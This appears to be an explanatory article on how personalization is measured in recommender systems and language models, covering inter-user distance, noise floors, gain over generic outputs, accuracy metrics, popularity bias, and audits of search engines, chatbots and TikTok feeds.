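# Measuring personalization in language models and recommender systems

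## What personalization means and what has to be measured

A system is personalized when its output depends on who is using it. An online bookshop is personalized if it shows each visitor different titles rather than the same bestseller list, and a chatbot is personalized if it answers the same question about dinner differently for a vegetarian and for someone who eats everything. Researchers measure personalization to find out how much the output depends on the user and whether users benefit. But they use the word for at least four different quantities, and a system can score high on one and low on another.

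Most of this research concerns recommender systems and language models. A recommender system predicts what a person will like from records of what that person and others have bought, watched or rated, then lists the best-scoring items. *Recommender Systems* (Lü, Medo and colleagues, 2012), a review of the field, explains the idea with film ratings. Two viewers both give *Titanic* five stars, and they give *2001: A Space Odyssey* one and two stars. Their ratings are similar, so if the first viewer gave *Casablanca* four stars, the second will probably like it too. A popularity baseline skips this comparison and recommends the most popular items to every user.

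A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, usually drawing each at random according to the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Without personalization, those probabilities depend only on the request and the text so far. *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) represents the personalized case as P(y | u, x), the probability of a response y given a request x and information u about the user. The same notation fits a recommender if y stands for a list of items.

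The u in that expression is the user context, which is the information a system has about a user, such as a profile, past clicks or past conversations. A language model can receive this information in several ways. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's answer to a question alone with its answers when the prompt also contains a written profile, a few passages from the user's history that resemble the question, or both. The answer to the question alone is the generic output, meaning what the system returns without user context.

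Taking the context away is also the most direct test of dependence. For each token in a response, Zhang, Lu and colleagues compute

log P(token | u, x, earlier tokens) − log P(token | x, earlier tokens).

Suppose the word "dance" has probability 0.20 when the profile mentions a love of lively places and 0.05 without the profile. The ratio is 4, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 1.39. A word that is equally likely either way, such as "the", scores 0. A high score shows that the profile made the word more likely. It can be evidence that the user wanted the word only if the word comes from text the user wrote.

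### Four quantities with one name

One meaning of personalization is difference between users. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) treats a search engine as personalized when different users get different results for the same query, as when "pizza" brings up Boston restaurants in Boston and New York ones in New York. *Solving the apparent diversity-accuracy dilemma of recommender systems* (Zhou, Kuscsik and colleagues, 2008) calls the average difference between users' recommendation lists "Personalization". Measuring this difference requires only the outputs that several users received for the same request, not knowledge of what any of them wanted.

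Measuring personalization requires a control for noise. Two identical searches can return different results because the search company has updated its index or is running an experiment on some of its visitors, and a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The noise floor is the difference between outputs when the user context is identical, and only differences above it count as personalization.

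Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same questions into their own accounts. They also put the questions repeatedly to the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no user attached. When asked to recommend companies, the models without a user named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in the users' accounts. The repeated calls estimate the noise floor, and the gap is far too wide to be sampling noise. Some of it may come from the chat products themselves, since the comparison changed the interface along with the user context. The gap also doesn't establish that users who weren't recommended Tesla got better suggestions, because a recommender that picked items at random from a large catalogue would also give its users very different lists.

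**Fit to the user.** Measuring fit means comparing an output with a reference, which is the output a particular user wrote, chose or said they wanted. For recommenders, these references already exist in the records. Zhou and colleagues removed a random 10% of the links between users and the items they had collected, ran each algorithm on the rest, and checked how high it ranked the missing items. This method counts an item as a miss if the user would have loved it but never came across it.

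References for text are harder to get, since somebody has to write them. *PerSEval* (Dasgupta, Chander and colleagues, 2024), a study of personalized summaries, uses a news dataset from Microsoft. To build the dataset, 103 English speakers each picked 50 articles that interested them out of 1,000, then wrote the headlines they would have preferred for 200 articles without seeing the original headlines. The dataset has about four references per article and a record of each reader's interests. Dasgupta and colleagues knew of no other dataset at the time that offered both.

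**Gain over the generic output.** People want many of the same things, so an output can fit a user well without drawing on the user context. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) therefore defines successful personalized generation as a response that improves on a generic one. To measure the improvement, an evaluator generates two outputs from the same model, one with the user context and one without, and scores both by the same standard.

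Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, give the formula for prediction models in medicine and similar fields, where the user context consists of attributes like age and sex. With C(h, s) for the average cost (the error rate, say) of model h on a group of people s,

gain for group s = C(generic model, s) − C(personalized model, s).

Suppose the generic model errs on 20% of patients in each of two equally large groups, while the personalized model errs on 10% of one group and 24% of the other. The gains are 0.10 and −0.04, which average 0.03. Cornelis and colleagues take the smallest group gain as the overall benefit, so here the benefit is −0.04. In a real case they cite, adding age and sex to a classifier for sleep apnea improved its overall performance but increased errors for older women and younger men.

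Personalization can also bring no gain. Zhang, Liu and August gave five language models personal details that human annotators had judged relevant to a request. Annotators then compared each personalized response with a generic one on a five-point scale, and in 54.6% of cases the personalized response was no better.

**Personalization as the user perceives it.** This covers whether people notice that a system has adapted to them, whether they like it, and what they do as a result. Outputs alone can't show this, so measuring it requires online evaluation (measuring what live users do), including users' answers to questions and records of their behavior, rather than offline evaluation (scoring on stored data). In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people sought advice from a language model every day for five days. Some used a model without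 personalization, and others used a model with access to their earlier conversations or their answers to an intake survey. Those with a personalized model came to differ from the rest in their attitudes and behavior around seeking advice and sharing information. Users ordinarily see only their own output, so how personalized it feels can differ from how much it actually depends on user context.

Many studies involve no real users. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a paper on tools that search the literature and write reports, counts 17 works that adapt models to simulated users and use other language models to score the results. Only ten of the 17 checked whether those scores were reliable. Even the human ratings in *Re-Centering Humans* came from three annotators who were estimating what another person would like. Zhang, Liu and August concede that researchers should ask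 the users themselves.

### Two meanings of accuracy

In research on personalization, "accuracy" usually means how closely an output matches the user's reference or later choice. A recommender is accurate if it gives a high rank to the film the user went on to watch, and a summarizer is accurate if its summary resembles the one the reader wrote. From here on, "accuracy" has only that sense, and "factual accuracy" means correctness about the world.

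Personalization and quality don't always go together. A generated headline may exactly match the one a reader wrote but misreport the article, because the reader misunderstood it. An accurate, well-written summary may focus on the half of the article that the reader wanted to skip.

The distinction also determines whether differences between users are desirable. Wang and colleagues' survey included two multiple-choice questions on college medicine, which have the same right answer for everyone. On one of them, the responses from users' accounts covered all four options. That variation is error, though people might want the same variation in restaurant recommendations. The researchers deliberately picked questions on which the models' answers already varied without any user information, so the example is weak evidence of how common the problem is. The gain formula works with both senses. In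 Cornelis and colleagues' medical cases, the target is the patient's actual condition, and personalization is supposed to raise factual accuracy.

### Distance, rank correlation and tests of the metrics

All of these comparisons require a measure of the distance between two outputs, which here runs from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for outputs with nothing in common. For example, two lists of ten films that share seven titles are 0.3 apart. The inter-user distance is the average distance between the outputs that pairs of users receive. Accuracy is based on the distance from an output to the user's reference, and a shorter distance means a more accurate output.

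There is no single obvious way to measure the distance between two texts. Some measures count shared words, and others compare numerical representations of meaning. Dasgupta and colleagues require a distance to be the same in both directions and to satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two texts is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. So if two readers' reference texts are 0.6 apart, no single text can be closer than 0.3 to both.

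Common word-overlap scores can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose the distance between two texts is one minus twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both. The one-word texts "storm" and "flood" are then at distance 1, but the text "storm flood" is at distance 1/3 from each, so the distance through it is only 2/3. With such a measure, a summary that includes something for every reader can look closer to each of them than it should.

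Two metrics may rank the same systems differently. A rank correlation measures how closely the rankings agree, from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). One version, Kendall's tau, is (C − D)/(C + D), where C is the number of pairs of systems that both metrics order the same way and D is the number they order differently. If one metric ranks three systems A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is 1/3. Spearman's coefficient, which is based on differences in rank, is 0.5 for the same two rankings, so values of the two coefficients should not be compared directly.

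Meta-evaluation, the testing of a metric itself, relies mainly on rank correlation. Usually, people judge the same outputs as the metric, and the correlation measures how closely the two rankings match. Dasgupta and colleagues report a Kendall correlation of 0.42 and a Spearman correlation of 0.62 between their own metric and human judgment. Without ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.42 means that the metric and people rank about 71% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

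### Two readers and three systems

The sections that follow compare the metrics on one example, with two readers taken from *PerSEval*. Alice has mostly been reading about the distress of civilians in the war between Israel and Hamas, while Bob has been following the fighting at the front. Both want a summary of the same article, which covers both subjects. The summaries they would have written themselves, called their references, are 0.6 apart.

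Three invented systems summarize the article for Alice and Bob. System Same gives both readers one text, which might cover a little of each subject. System Off-target gives them two quite different texts, neither about what its reader wanted. One could be about the Israeli prime minister and the other about protests. System Fitted gives Alice more on civilians and Bob more on the fighting, though neither text quite matches its reader's reference.

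| System | Distance between the two readers' texts | Distance from each text to its reader's reference |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0 | 0.35 |
| Off-target | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Fitted | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Most people would probably call System Fitted the most personalized, although it comes first in neither column. System Same comes closest to what each reader wanted, but it does not distinguish between them. The texts from System Off-target differ from each other exactly as much as the references do, but they would disappoint both readers. The table cannot show gain, because it contains no generic summary, or perceived personalization, because nobody has asked Alice and Bob.

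## Comparing the outputs that different users receive

The simplest way to measure personalization is to give several users the same request and compare what they get back. With recommendation lists, this means counting shared items. If two lists have L items each and Q items in common, the distance between them is

distance = 1 − Q/L.

The distance between two users' lists of equal length is the fraction of items in one list that are missing from the other. The inter-user distance is the average of this fraction over all pairs of users. Suppose three people each get a list of ten films. The first and second lists share seven films, the first and third share four, and the second and third share one. The distances between these pairs are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, so the inter-user distance is 0.6.

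This measure has several names. *Ultra accurate personalized recommendation via eliminating redundant correlations* (2008) calls it the Hamming distance and treats it as a measure of diversity. *Network-based recommendation algorithms* (2015), a review, follows Zhou and colleagues in calling it personalization, and lists a high value as one sign of a good recommender.

There is a shortcut for computing it that also shows its main limitation. If c users receive a certain item, that item is shared by c(c − 1)/2 pairs of users. Adding up over all items, for n users,

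inter-user distance = 1 − (sum of c(c − 1) over all items) / (L × n(n − 1)).

In the example, one film is on all three lists and nine films are on two lists each. The sum is 6 + 18 = 24 and the denominator is 10 × 3 × 2 = 60, so the result is again 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. The formula depends on how many lists each item appears on, not on who received which list. If a service shuffled its finished lists among its users, so that the horror fan got the romance fan's films, its score would stay the same. Likewise, if System Fitted gave Alice's summary to Bob and Bob's to Alice, the two texts would still be 0.5 apart.

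### Cosine, Jaccard and edit distance

*Ontology-based Context Aware Recommender System Application for Tourism* (Camacho and Cruz, 2023) defines personalization as one minus the average cosine similarity between users' lists. Each list becomes a vector with one position for every item in the catalogue, containing a 1 if the item is on the list and a 0 if not. The cosine similarity of two lists is the number of items they share, Q, divided by the product of their vectors' magnitudes. For two lists of L items, that is Q/(√L × √L), or Q/L, so this measure equals the inter-user distance whenever the lists have the same length.

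The Jaccard index divides the number of items two lists share by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of ten with five items in common contain 15 distinct items, so the index is 5/15 and the Jaccard distance, one minus the index, is 0.67. The overlap distance for the same lists is 0.5. For lists of equal length with overlap distance d, the Jaccard distance is 2d/(1 + d).

Overlap and Jaccard distance put individual pairs of lists in the same order, but their averages can disagree about which of two systems is more personalized. For example, one service might divide a large number of users into two equal groups and give each group its own list, with no items in common. About half of all pairs are at distance 0 and half at distance 1, so the average is about 0.5 by either measure. A second service gives everyone the same six items plus four that nobody else gets, so every pair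 is at distance 0.4 by overlap and 0.57 by Jaccard. The first service is therefore more personalized than the second by overlap but less personalized by Jaccard.

Unlike these measures, edit distance depends on the order of the items. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighboring items that turns one list into the other. In an example from Hannák and colleagues, the lists [a, b, c] and [c, b] are two edits apart, one swap and one insertion. Dividing the edit distance by the length of the longer list gives a number from 0 to 1.

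| Two lists being compared | Overlap (1 − Q/L) | Cosine distance | Jaccard distance | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten items each, five shared and in the same places | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 5 |
| The same ten items, with the top two swapped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Five items, and the same five followed by five more | not defined | 0.29 | 0.5 | 5 |

The order of results matters because people look mostly at the top of a list. When Hannák and colleagues compared people logged in to Google with people whose browsers kept no cookies, the Jaccard index showed no difference, but the order of the results differed by two edits on average.

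### High scores without personalization

A recommender that picks items at random gets a nearly perfect score for the distance between users' lists. If it draws L items from a catalogue of N, any item on one user's list has an L/N chance of being on another's, so the expected distance is 1 − L/N. For lists of ten from 1,000 items, that is 0.99. Hardly any real recommender could beat it, because any method that has learned what people like will recommend some items to many of them.

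The same formula shows why scores from different datasets are hard to compare. Camacho and Cruz tested their system with lists of five items from a catalogue of 29, so random lists would score only 0.83. Longer lists also overlap more. Zhou and colleagues found that scores changed considerably between lists of 10, 20 and 50 items, although the ranking of their algorithms did not.

A popularity baseline scores above 0, even though it ranks items the same way for everyone, because recommenders usually leave out what a user already has. Someone who has seen none of the ten most popular films gets numbers 1 to 10, while someone who has seen only the top three gets numbers 4 to 13, so their lists are 0.3 apart. Zhou and colleagues measured an inter-user distance of 0.450 for popularity lists on film ratings from Netflix, 0.178 on music ratings and 0.097 on web bookmarks. The Netflix score is the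 highest because so many users have already seen the most popular films. On average, 31.7% of users had collected each of the top 20 films, compared with 5.6% for the top 20 bookmarks. User context affects these lists only by determining which items are left out.

An algorithm can also err by favoring obscure items. HeatS, one of Zhou and colleagues' algorithms, gives high scores to items that few people have collected. There are many such items, so two users rarely get the same ones, and HeatS had the highest inter-user distance on all three datasets. Its distance on Netflix was 0.821, but films held out for testing appeared in its top 20 only about a ninth as often as in random lists.

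Inter-user distance can fall while recommendations improve. When Camacho and Cruz added a filter that removed items with poor ratings, the distance dropped from 0.51 to zero, while precision (roughly, the share of recommended items that the user liked) rose from 0.092 to 0.219. The filtered system recommended only five of the 29 items (17%), and everyone got the same five. The test used 98 invented users, so the exact numbers matter less than how the filter produced them. Any quality filter on a small catalogue could leave so few items that all users get the same ones.

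### Paired accounts and the noise floor

An evaluator can detect the random recommender by requesting a second list for the same user. The two lists will be 0.99 apart, as lists for two different users are, so subtracting this noise floor from the distance between users leaves nothing.

In a 2013 study, Hannák and colleagues worked out how to compare the web search results that different users receive, using data from late 2012. Besides index updates and experiments on visitors, they had to control for three other sources of noise. Google's data centers were not perfectly synchronized, and the search engine tailored results to location and carried information over from one search to the next. After a search for "hawaii", a search from Boston for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters returned pages about the chain in Hawaii. In their tests, this carry-over disappeared after ten minutes.

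The test accounts ran each query at the same moment, through the same Google IP address and usually from the same local network, with 11 minutes between searches. Each experiment also included two accounts with identical settings and behavior, so any difference between their results had to be noise.

To study real people, the researchers recruited 200 American workers with Google accounts, and each ran 80 searches through a computer that the researchers controlled. Whenever a worker's query came in, the computer sent the same query from two nearly fresh Google accounts. The measure of personalization was

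(share of results that differ between the worker and a fresh account) − (share that differ between the two fresh accounts).

Hannák and colleagues found that an average of 11.7% of Google search results differed because of personalization, with more differences in the lower results than at the top. They regarded this figure as a lower bound because their setup required an unencrypted version of Google that switched off some personalization. Results varied most for queries such as "gap" and "home depot", often because users were shown nearby stores, and least for queries such as "what is gout".

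Subtracting the noise floor can underestimate personalization. Suppose noise changes 10% of results and user context independently changes 20%. A result stays the same only if neither changes it, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time, so 28% differ. Subtracting the 10% noise floor leaves 18%, which is less than the true 20%. The error is small here but grows with the noise.

To find the causes, the researchers then compared accounts that differed in only one respect. Each account ran 120 queries a day for a week. Location changed the results. Lists from different states had an average Jaccard index of 0.91, compared with 1 for identical lists, and were about two edits apart. Being logged in changed the order of results. Gender, age, browser, past searches, past clicks and browsing history had no effect above the noise floor. The lack of an effect from history surprised the researchers,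 who suggested that it may affect results only briefly, through carry-over from one search to the next. These findings describe Google in 2012, but the paired control is still the standard way to account for noise.

Even this control would miss a recommender that draws a random list once for each user, stores it, and returns it every time. Repeated requests would show no noise, and the inter-user distance would still be 0.99. The noise floor separates stable differences from unstable ones, but testing whether the stable differences follow what users want requires references.

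### Separating users from sampling in chatbots

Language models have a much higher noise floor than search engines because they normally choose their words at random. Wang and colleagues ran the largest study discussed here of how much chatbot answers vary in real use. Using their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, 800 participants each pasted 13 questions into separate new conversations and copied the answers into a survey. Nine questions asked for five recommendations each, on subjects from haircuts to credit cards. Two came from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional knowledge, and two from ETHICS, a benchmark for judging whether an action is morally acceptable.

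For the nine recommendation questions, the researchers took 100 responses from each setting and computed three numbers. The first is the count of different options, which ranges from 5 if all responses name the same options to 500 if no two responses share one. The second is how often, on average, the five most popular options appear. The third is entropy, which is highest when the responses are spread evenly over many options and ranges here from 1.61 (the natural logarithm of 5) to 6.21 (the logarithm of 500). Like inter-user distance, all three depend only on how many responses name each option.

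On every question and every measure, answers from users' accounts varied more than repeated answers from the underlying models. We can roughly convert the figures for Tesla and Patagonia to distances. The underlying models named Tesla 93% of the time, so two of their responses would both include it about 86% of the time (0.93 × 0.93), and both would include Patagonia about 83% of the time. Two responses would therefore share an average of about 1.7 items out of five from these companies alone, so the average distance is at most 0.66. In users' accounts, the rates were 35% and 37%, so the two companies add only about 0.26 shared items, and the average distance could be up to 0.95.

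Part of that gap could still come from the chat products. Wang and colleagues also tested simulated users, for whom they sent the model the question together with some user context. Since these calls bypassed the chat products, just as the repeated calls did, the added text was the only difference. They tried three kinds of context:

- a randomly chosen conversation from a public collection of chats
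- the conversations in that collection most similar to the question
- a short invented profile

The answers with profiles tended to vary most, even more than those from real accounts. User context alone can therefore produce as much variation as the accounts showed. This doesn't show that context caused the variation between accounts, because the profiles were unusually colorful. Each combined a random persona, such as a mayor working on village health care, with five random statements, such as "I have eight grandchildren." A real account may hold much less information.

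Benchmark scores also varied between simulated users. Wang and colleagues ran 514 MMLU questions for ten of them, and the spread in scores was about 3.7 percentage points, the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. On 23% of the questions for GPT-4o mini and 25% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, at least one user with a chat history got an answer that had not appeared in ten calls without context.

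Some of those new answers must be due to chance. Suppose a model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, with or without context. The rarer answer has a 60% chance of being absent from the first ten calls and a 40% chance of appearing in the next ten, so a "new" answer would appear 24% of the time even if context had no effect. Models are far more consistent than this on many questions, so chance probably explains only part of the result. A fair comparison would be with a second set of ten calls without context.

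The study has a similar gap on the human side, since no participant asked the same question twice. If each had, the researchers could have computed

effect of user context = average distance between accounts − average distance between repeated answers in one account.

For example, if answers were 0.8 apart between accounts and 0.6 apart within them, the context would account for 0.2. This subtraction would be the chatbot equivalent of Hannák and colleagues' twin accounts, and it would remove the effect of the chat product, which is the same in both figures.

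The study also had ordinary survey problems. Of the 1,606 people who started, half dropped out, many because they didn't want to log in or found the chatbot slow. The researchers checked 50 of the conversation links participants submitted, and 32 led to the right question. Four of those 32 contained earlier conversation, contrary to the instructions, which could affect the answer as carry-over does in a search engine.

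A new account is a safer control than one with its memory wiped, because answers from a wiped account may still depend on the user. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika by filling accounts with the details of invented people, deleting the memories, and then questioning the chatbots. Deletion greatly reduced what the chatbots disclosed, but all five still disclosed some information.

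### Audits of feeds

Video feeds present a different difficulty because they respond to everything the user does, so just looking at a feed changes what comes next. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes two imperfect methods that researchers usually choose between. Recruited users behave realistically, but they have histories and tastes that researchers cannot fully observe. Accounts run by researchers have known histories, but their behavior is simple and repetitive. The paper proposes using AI agents to make these accounts behave in more varied ways.

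Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found a way to make twin accounts on TikTok. They recorded the data the app sent to TikTok's servers while videos played on one account, altered the data so that it appeared to come from a new account, and resent it. This gave the new account the same viewing history, though no videos had been played on it.

To test the method, the researchers trained one account by watching cooking videos, copied it four times, and added three accounts without any history. They then requested the next 200 videos for each of the eight accounts without sending back any viewing signals. The copies received far more cooking videos than the accounts without history, and the copies and the original did not differ from one another by a statistically significant amount. The researchers compared the share of videos on a topic rather than the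 number of videos the accounts had in common, because TikTok's feed is partly random and accounts with identical histories can receive different videos. With 200 videos, though, a share of around 40% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points at the 99% confidence level they used, so the test could have missed moderate differences between copies.

In the main experiment, accounts searched for a topic, watched 25 of the videos they found, and then scrolled through 200 videos in the feed, watching only those on the topic. Cooking videos made up 44.5% of the feed for accounts interested in cooking, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the shares were 44.5% and 1.5%, and for fitness 38% and 1.5%. The accounts without an interest provide the generic output for comparison. Without them, personalization would seem equally strong for cooking and sports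 betting, even though cooking videos are common on TikTok anyway.

Copies also allowed the researchers to test single actions. Among accounts that started with the same cooking history, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for those that kept watching them, 16% for those that skipped them, and 4.75% for those that marked them "Not Interested". The last share was not significantly different from that of an account with no such history. Because the histories were the same up to that point, the differences are good evidence of what each action does.

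Such findings go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found significant changes. Watching a video had the strongest effect on the feed, while following an account on the website seemed to have no effect. Repeating the audits took about nine person-months.

### Variation between users and within one user

Inter-user distance does not measure how varied each person's own list is. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did with Camacho and Cruz's quality filter. Everyone got the same five items, so the distance between users' lists fell to zero, but the average variety of categories within a list rose from 0.21 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1.

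Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, separate the two kinds of variation in what people consume. They place every item on a scale of genre and compute, for each user, the mean and the variance of the genres of the items consumed. Then

between-user variation = variance of the users' means,

within-user variation = average of the users' variances.

Suppose one user watches films at positions 2 and 4 on the scale and another watches films at 6 and 8. Their means are 3 and 7, so the between-user variance is 4, and the within-user variance is 1. If the first user instead watches films at 1 and 7, and the second at 3 and 9, the means are 4 and 6, so the between-user variance is 1 and the within-user variance is 9. The overlap distance is 1 in both cases because the users have no film in common, even though their tastes span much of the same range in the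 second case.

Anwar and colleagues describe a filter bubble as people with different tastes consuming different things, and they measure its strength as the ratio of between-user to within-user variation. Their measure of homogeneity is high only when both kinds of variation are low, so that people consume similar things from a narrow range. Under these definitions, filter bubbles and homogeneity can both decrease if individuals start to consume more widely, whereas earlier work had treated the two as opposites.

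Comparing users by their means can hide differences between them. Someone who watches equal numbers of films at 0 and 10 has the same mean as someone who watches only films at 5, so the measured between-user variation is zero even though the two have no films in common. A single scale also describes taste only crudely.

To see how recommenders affect the two quantities, Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users who each consumed one item in each of 100 rounds. A user's benefit from an item was its quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's preferred genre. Users had only rough estimates of both, and some also got help from a recommender. One recommender showed them how many people had consumed each item. A second, personalized one showed a count weighted toward people with similar histories, and a third showed both numbers.

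All three recommenders reduced between-user variation compared with no recommender, and left within-user variation almost unchanged. The reduction came from a feedback loop. Most users preferred genres near the middle of the scale, so users consumed items there the most, and the recommenders then steered everyone toward those items, including people with unusual tastes. Revealing the true quality of every item led users to explore, which reduced between-user variation but increased within-user variation.

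Anwar and colleagues found that a personalized recommender gave users different recommendations but still made their consumption more alike than when they chose for themselves. An audit of its outputs would find a positive inter-user distance because it would compare the recommender with a system that treats everyone the same. The result comes from a simulation, though it also held when the researchers gave the preferences two peaks instead of one. They do not claim that a weaker filter bubble is always better. They suggest that a news provider might want its readers to have more in common and also to encounter a wider range of views. The recommenders based on past consumption achieved only the first of these goals.

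## Accuracy scores for recommendations and the popularity baseline

A random recommender gives users very different lists, so a test of personalization also has to check whether each list suits its user. Evaluators usually hide some of the items the user clicked, bought or rated highly from the recommender, then compare the list with these held-out items.

For a list of L items, the two simplest scores are

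precision = (held-out items on the list) / L,

recall = (held-out items on the list) / (all of the user's held-out items).

Neither of the first two scores depends on the order of the list. A third score, normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), gives more credit for hits near the top. A hit at position p adds 1/log₂(p + 1) to the total, and nDCG is that total divided by the total for the best possible list.

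Suppose a user has three held-out films, and a list of five recommendations includes two of them, in second and fourth place. Precision is 2/5 = 0.4 and recall is 2/3 = 0.67. For nDCG, the two hits score 0.63 and 0.43, which add up to 1.06. The best possible list would start with all three films and score 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13, so nDCG is 1.06/2.13 = 0.50. Moving the two hits to the first two places would raise nDCG to 0.77 and leave precision and recall unchanged.

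These scores depend heavily on the setup. If each user has only one held-out item, precision for a list of ten cannot exceed 0.1. Longer lists raise recall but usually lower precision.

### Why held-out clicks favor popular items

People can only click on items they come across, and these depend partly on what the service has already recommended. Popular items are the ones that many people have clicked or rated, so a random sample of past ratings contains many of them. A recommender can therefore score well by listing popular items that users already know.

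Zhou and colleagues first ran an ordinary test on their Netflix data, in which the popularity baseline had 58.7 times the precision of random lists and easily beat HeatS, an algorithm that favors obscure items. They then held out only films that fewer than 100 users had collected. The popularity baseline found none of these films, and HeatS came first of the four algorithms, although its top 20 did slightly worse than random lists.

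A more direct test is to ask users about the recommendations. Smucker and Chamani (2025), in *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives*, recruited users of the film site MovieLens and had 22 algorithms recommend films that each user had not rated. The 51 people who finished judged about 670 films each from a poster, a plot summary and similar details. They reported how much they wanted to watch each film and the rating they expected to give it, or their actual rating if they had seen it.

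The popularity baseline ranked 11th of 22 algorithms when the researchers scored them on held-out ratings from these 51 people, but 19th when they used the new judgments, counting films rated four stars or more. Ranking the algorithms by how much people wanted to watch the films gave almost the same order as ranking them by the new ratings (Kendall's tau = 0.96).

Some of that drop may come from the choice of participants. They had rated 1,425 films on average, compared with 191 for a random sample of MovieLens users, and the new test excluded every film they had rated. If such enthusiasts hadn't rated a famous film, they may have decided to skip it. The popularity baseline might do better with newcomers, who have seen fewer of the famous films.

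Collecting so many judgments is expensive. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) proposes having a language model fill in the missing ones. To test whether this reduces the bias, the researchers rank recommenders by the average popularity of the items they recommend and correlate that ranking with the ranking by accuracy. If the correlation falls when the new judgments are added, the evaluation favors popular items less.

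### Gain over the popularity baseline

Suppose a service holds out one click per user, and 30% of those clicks fall on ten items. Showing everyone those ten items gives a recall of 0.30 and an inter-user distance of 0. This list resembles System Same, which came closest to what Alice and Bob wanted but did not distinguish between them.

Suppose the ten most popular items on one service get 30% of the clicks. A recommender with a recall of 0.33 then gains only 0.03 over the popularity baseline, which recommends those ten items to everyone. On another service, the ten most popular items might get 5% of the clicks, and a recommender with a recall of 0.20 would gain 0.15. The first recommender has higher recall, but the second gains much more from personalization. For a fair comparison, the evaluator has to choose the popular items without looking at the held-out clicks.

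Zhou and colleagues' results show how much the baseline matters. ProbS, their most accurate single algorithm, bases its recommendations on each user's collection. The table compares the precision of 20-item lists from ProbS, random selection and the popularity baseline.

| Dataset | Popularity baseline relative to random | ProbS relative to random | ProbS relative to popularity baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
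| Netflix films | 58.7 | 70.4 | 1.2 |
| Music | 57.3 | 185 | 3.2 |
| Web bookmarks | 147 | 254 | 1.7 |

On Netflix, ProbS has 70 times the precision of random lists, but a list of the most popular films achieves most of that precision. ProbS improves most over random lists on bookmarks, while its largest improvement over the popularity baseline is on music.

The gain over popularity is an imperfect measure of personalization. A recommender could find rare favorites for 30% of users but miss the 30% whom popular items would have satisfied, so its gain would be zero even though it was highly personalized. A gain can also come from a better list that is the same for everyone. In Smucker and Chamani's study, ranking films by average rating, adjusted for films with few ratings, beat ranking by popularity once people judged the recommendations. Comparing the same system with and without user context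 avoids this second problem.

### Scoring against a sample of items

Ranking a whole catalogue for every user takes a lot of computation, so many researchers rank the held-out item against a small random sample instead. Sampling can change which recommender scores best. Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, give an example with three recommenders, a catalogue of 10,000 items and five held-out items.

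| Recommender | Positions of the held-out items | Recall at 10, full catalogue | Recall at 10, with 99 sampled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0 | 0.40 |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

Only Recommender C ever ranks a held-out item in the top ten of the full catalogue, but Recommender A gets a perfect score when each held-out item is ranked against 99 random items. An item in 100th place ranks above 99% of the catalogue, so on average about one of the 99 random items will rank above it, putting it near second place in the sample. A top-ten place among these 100 items corresponds roughly to a place in the top 1,000 of the catalogue, which extends far beyond where most users look.

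Drawing more samples of the same size doesn't solve the problem, because the error is a bias and not just noise. In a test with real algorithms on MovieLens ratings, Krichene and Rendle found that sampling made the worst recommender look like the best on recall and nDCG. They recommend avoiding sampling, or else estimating the position in the full catalogue first. With n items in the catalogue and m in the sample,

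estimated position = 1 + (n − 1) × (position in sample − 1) / m.

The correction changes second place in the example to 102nd, close to the true position of 100th. But first place stays first, so no sampled position corresponds to anything between 1st and 102nd. In tests, the correction made it easier to identify the right order of the algorithms, but it also made the scores noisier. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) develops better estimators but notes the same coarseness.

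Sampling remains common in tests of language models, where ranking thousands of items is especially slow. *An Efficient LLM-based Evolutional Recommendation with Locate-Forget-Update Paradigm* (2025) ranks the held-out item against 29 random ones. *Do Evidence-Reading Diagnostics Improve Interface Selection in Small LLM Recommenders?* (2026) uses eight candidates and warns that the resulting scores are not equivalent to scores for a full catalogue.

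Accuracy depends on which alternatives are used as well as how many. *Learning the Platform, Not the Learner* (2026) tested small language models on recommending a student's next learning activity from 20 candidates. With random alternatives on one dataset, a model with half a billion parameters ranked the right activity first 60% of the time. With harder alternatives, no model of up to seven billion parameters scored above 9%, when guessing would give 5%. Among random alternatives, the right activity was usually the only one on the same topic as the student's last activity, so recognizing the topic was enough.

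### Recent comparisons with language models

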